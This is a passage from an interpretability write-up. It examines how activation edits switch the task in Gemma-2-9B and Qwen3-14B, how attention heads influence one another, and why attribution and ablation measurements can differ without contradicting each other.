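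In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers also changed the task internally without changing the written instruction. Each prompt asked either whether fact 1 was present or whether fact 2 was, and they added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to an early layer. Both models then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Random edits changed no answers. In Gemma, H2 and H3 had responded mainly to the requested fact, and after the edit they responded mainly to the other one.

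The researchers next tried to predict how H3 responds to a change in H2. They nudged H2 and recorded the effect on H3, with and without the internal edit, to get a response map for each condition. Then they replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt with one altered fact. The map for the current condition predicted H3's response better than the average of the two maps did, with 53.6% less squared error in Gemma but only 5.0% less in Qwen. They tested each map only on the prompt it came from, so we don't yet know whether it would predict responses on other prompts.

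None of this requires a change in any weight, but the study doesn't identify what does change. All later computation could change in response to the nudge, so influence includes effects through content, routing, MLP features and normalization. In Gemma and Qwen, the nudge at the last token cannot alter earlier positions. A later head at that token can therefore respond only through its query or through what it reads from that token, which makes routing a plausible part of the explanation.

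The prompts about fact 1 and fact 2 differ in a single digit, so swapping attention patterns between them would be a direct test. If the swap makes H2's influence on H3 under the first instruction match its influence under the second, attention accounts for the difference. If the influence stays the same, MLP features are a more likely cause. Either way, these heads explain little of the task switch, since restoring H2 or H3 to its original output reversed at most 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

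### Errors and different questions

Two results contradict each other only if they describe the effect of the same change to the same source on the same target, with the same parts of the model held fixed. Suppose an attribution graph predicts that removing a feature lowers a target by 0.6, and an experiment measures a drop of 0.1. If the experiment froze attention and normalization and held the same features fixed as in the graph, one of the results is wrong, and the replacement model is the first thing to check. If everything in the model could respond to the removal, both numbers may be right.

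Both measurements are correct for the head that contributes 0.5 to a logit but whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. The first is what the head added in this run, and the second is how much lower the logit would be without it. Someone explaining the answer needs the first number, while someone trying to remove a behavior from the model needs the second and will also have to disable the backups. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acted or with the circuits that would have replaced it, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation may help answer this.

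Part of the dispute over dormant pathways has the same source. Patching the MLP in layer 8 can steer GPT-2's choice of name, but that doesn't mean the model uses this MLP to choose names when it runs unpatched. This distinction is decisive for explaining the model's ordinary answers, though it hardly matters for steering.

Averaging an effect over tasks can misrepresent it in each task. H1's influence on H2 in Falcon averages about −0.007 over the two tasks, which is half its strength in one task and has the wrong sign for the other. Experimenters should also rule out chance before treating any disagreement as meaningful. McGrath and colleagues drew replacement activations from 15 other prompts for each test because the result varied substantially from one replacement to the next. If an experiment uses only one replacement, an apparent conflict with the weights may disappear when someone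 repeats it.
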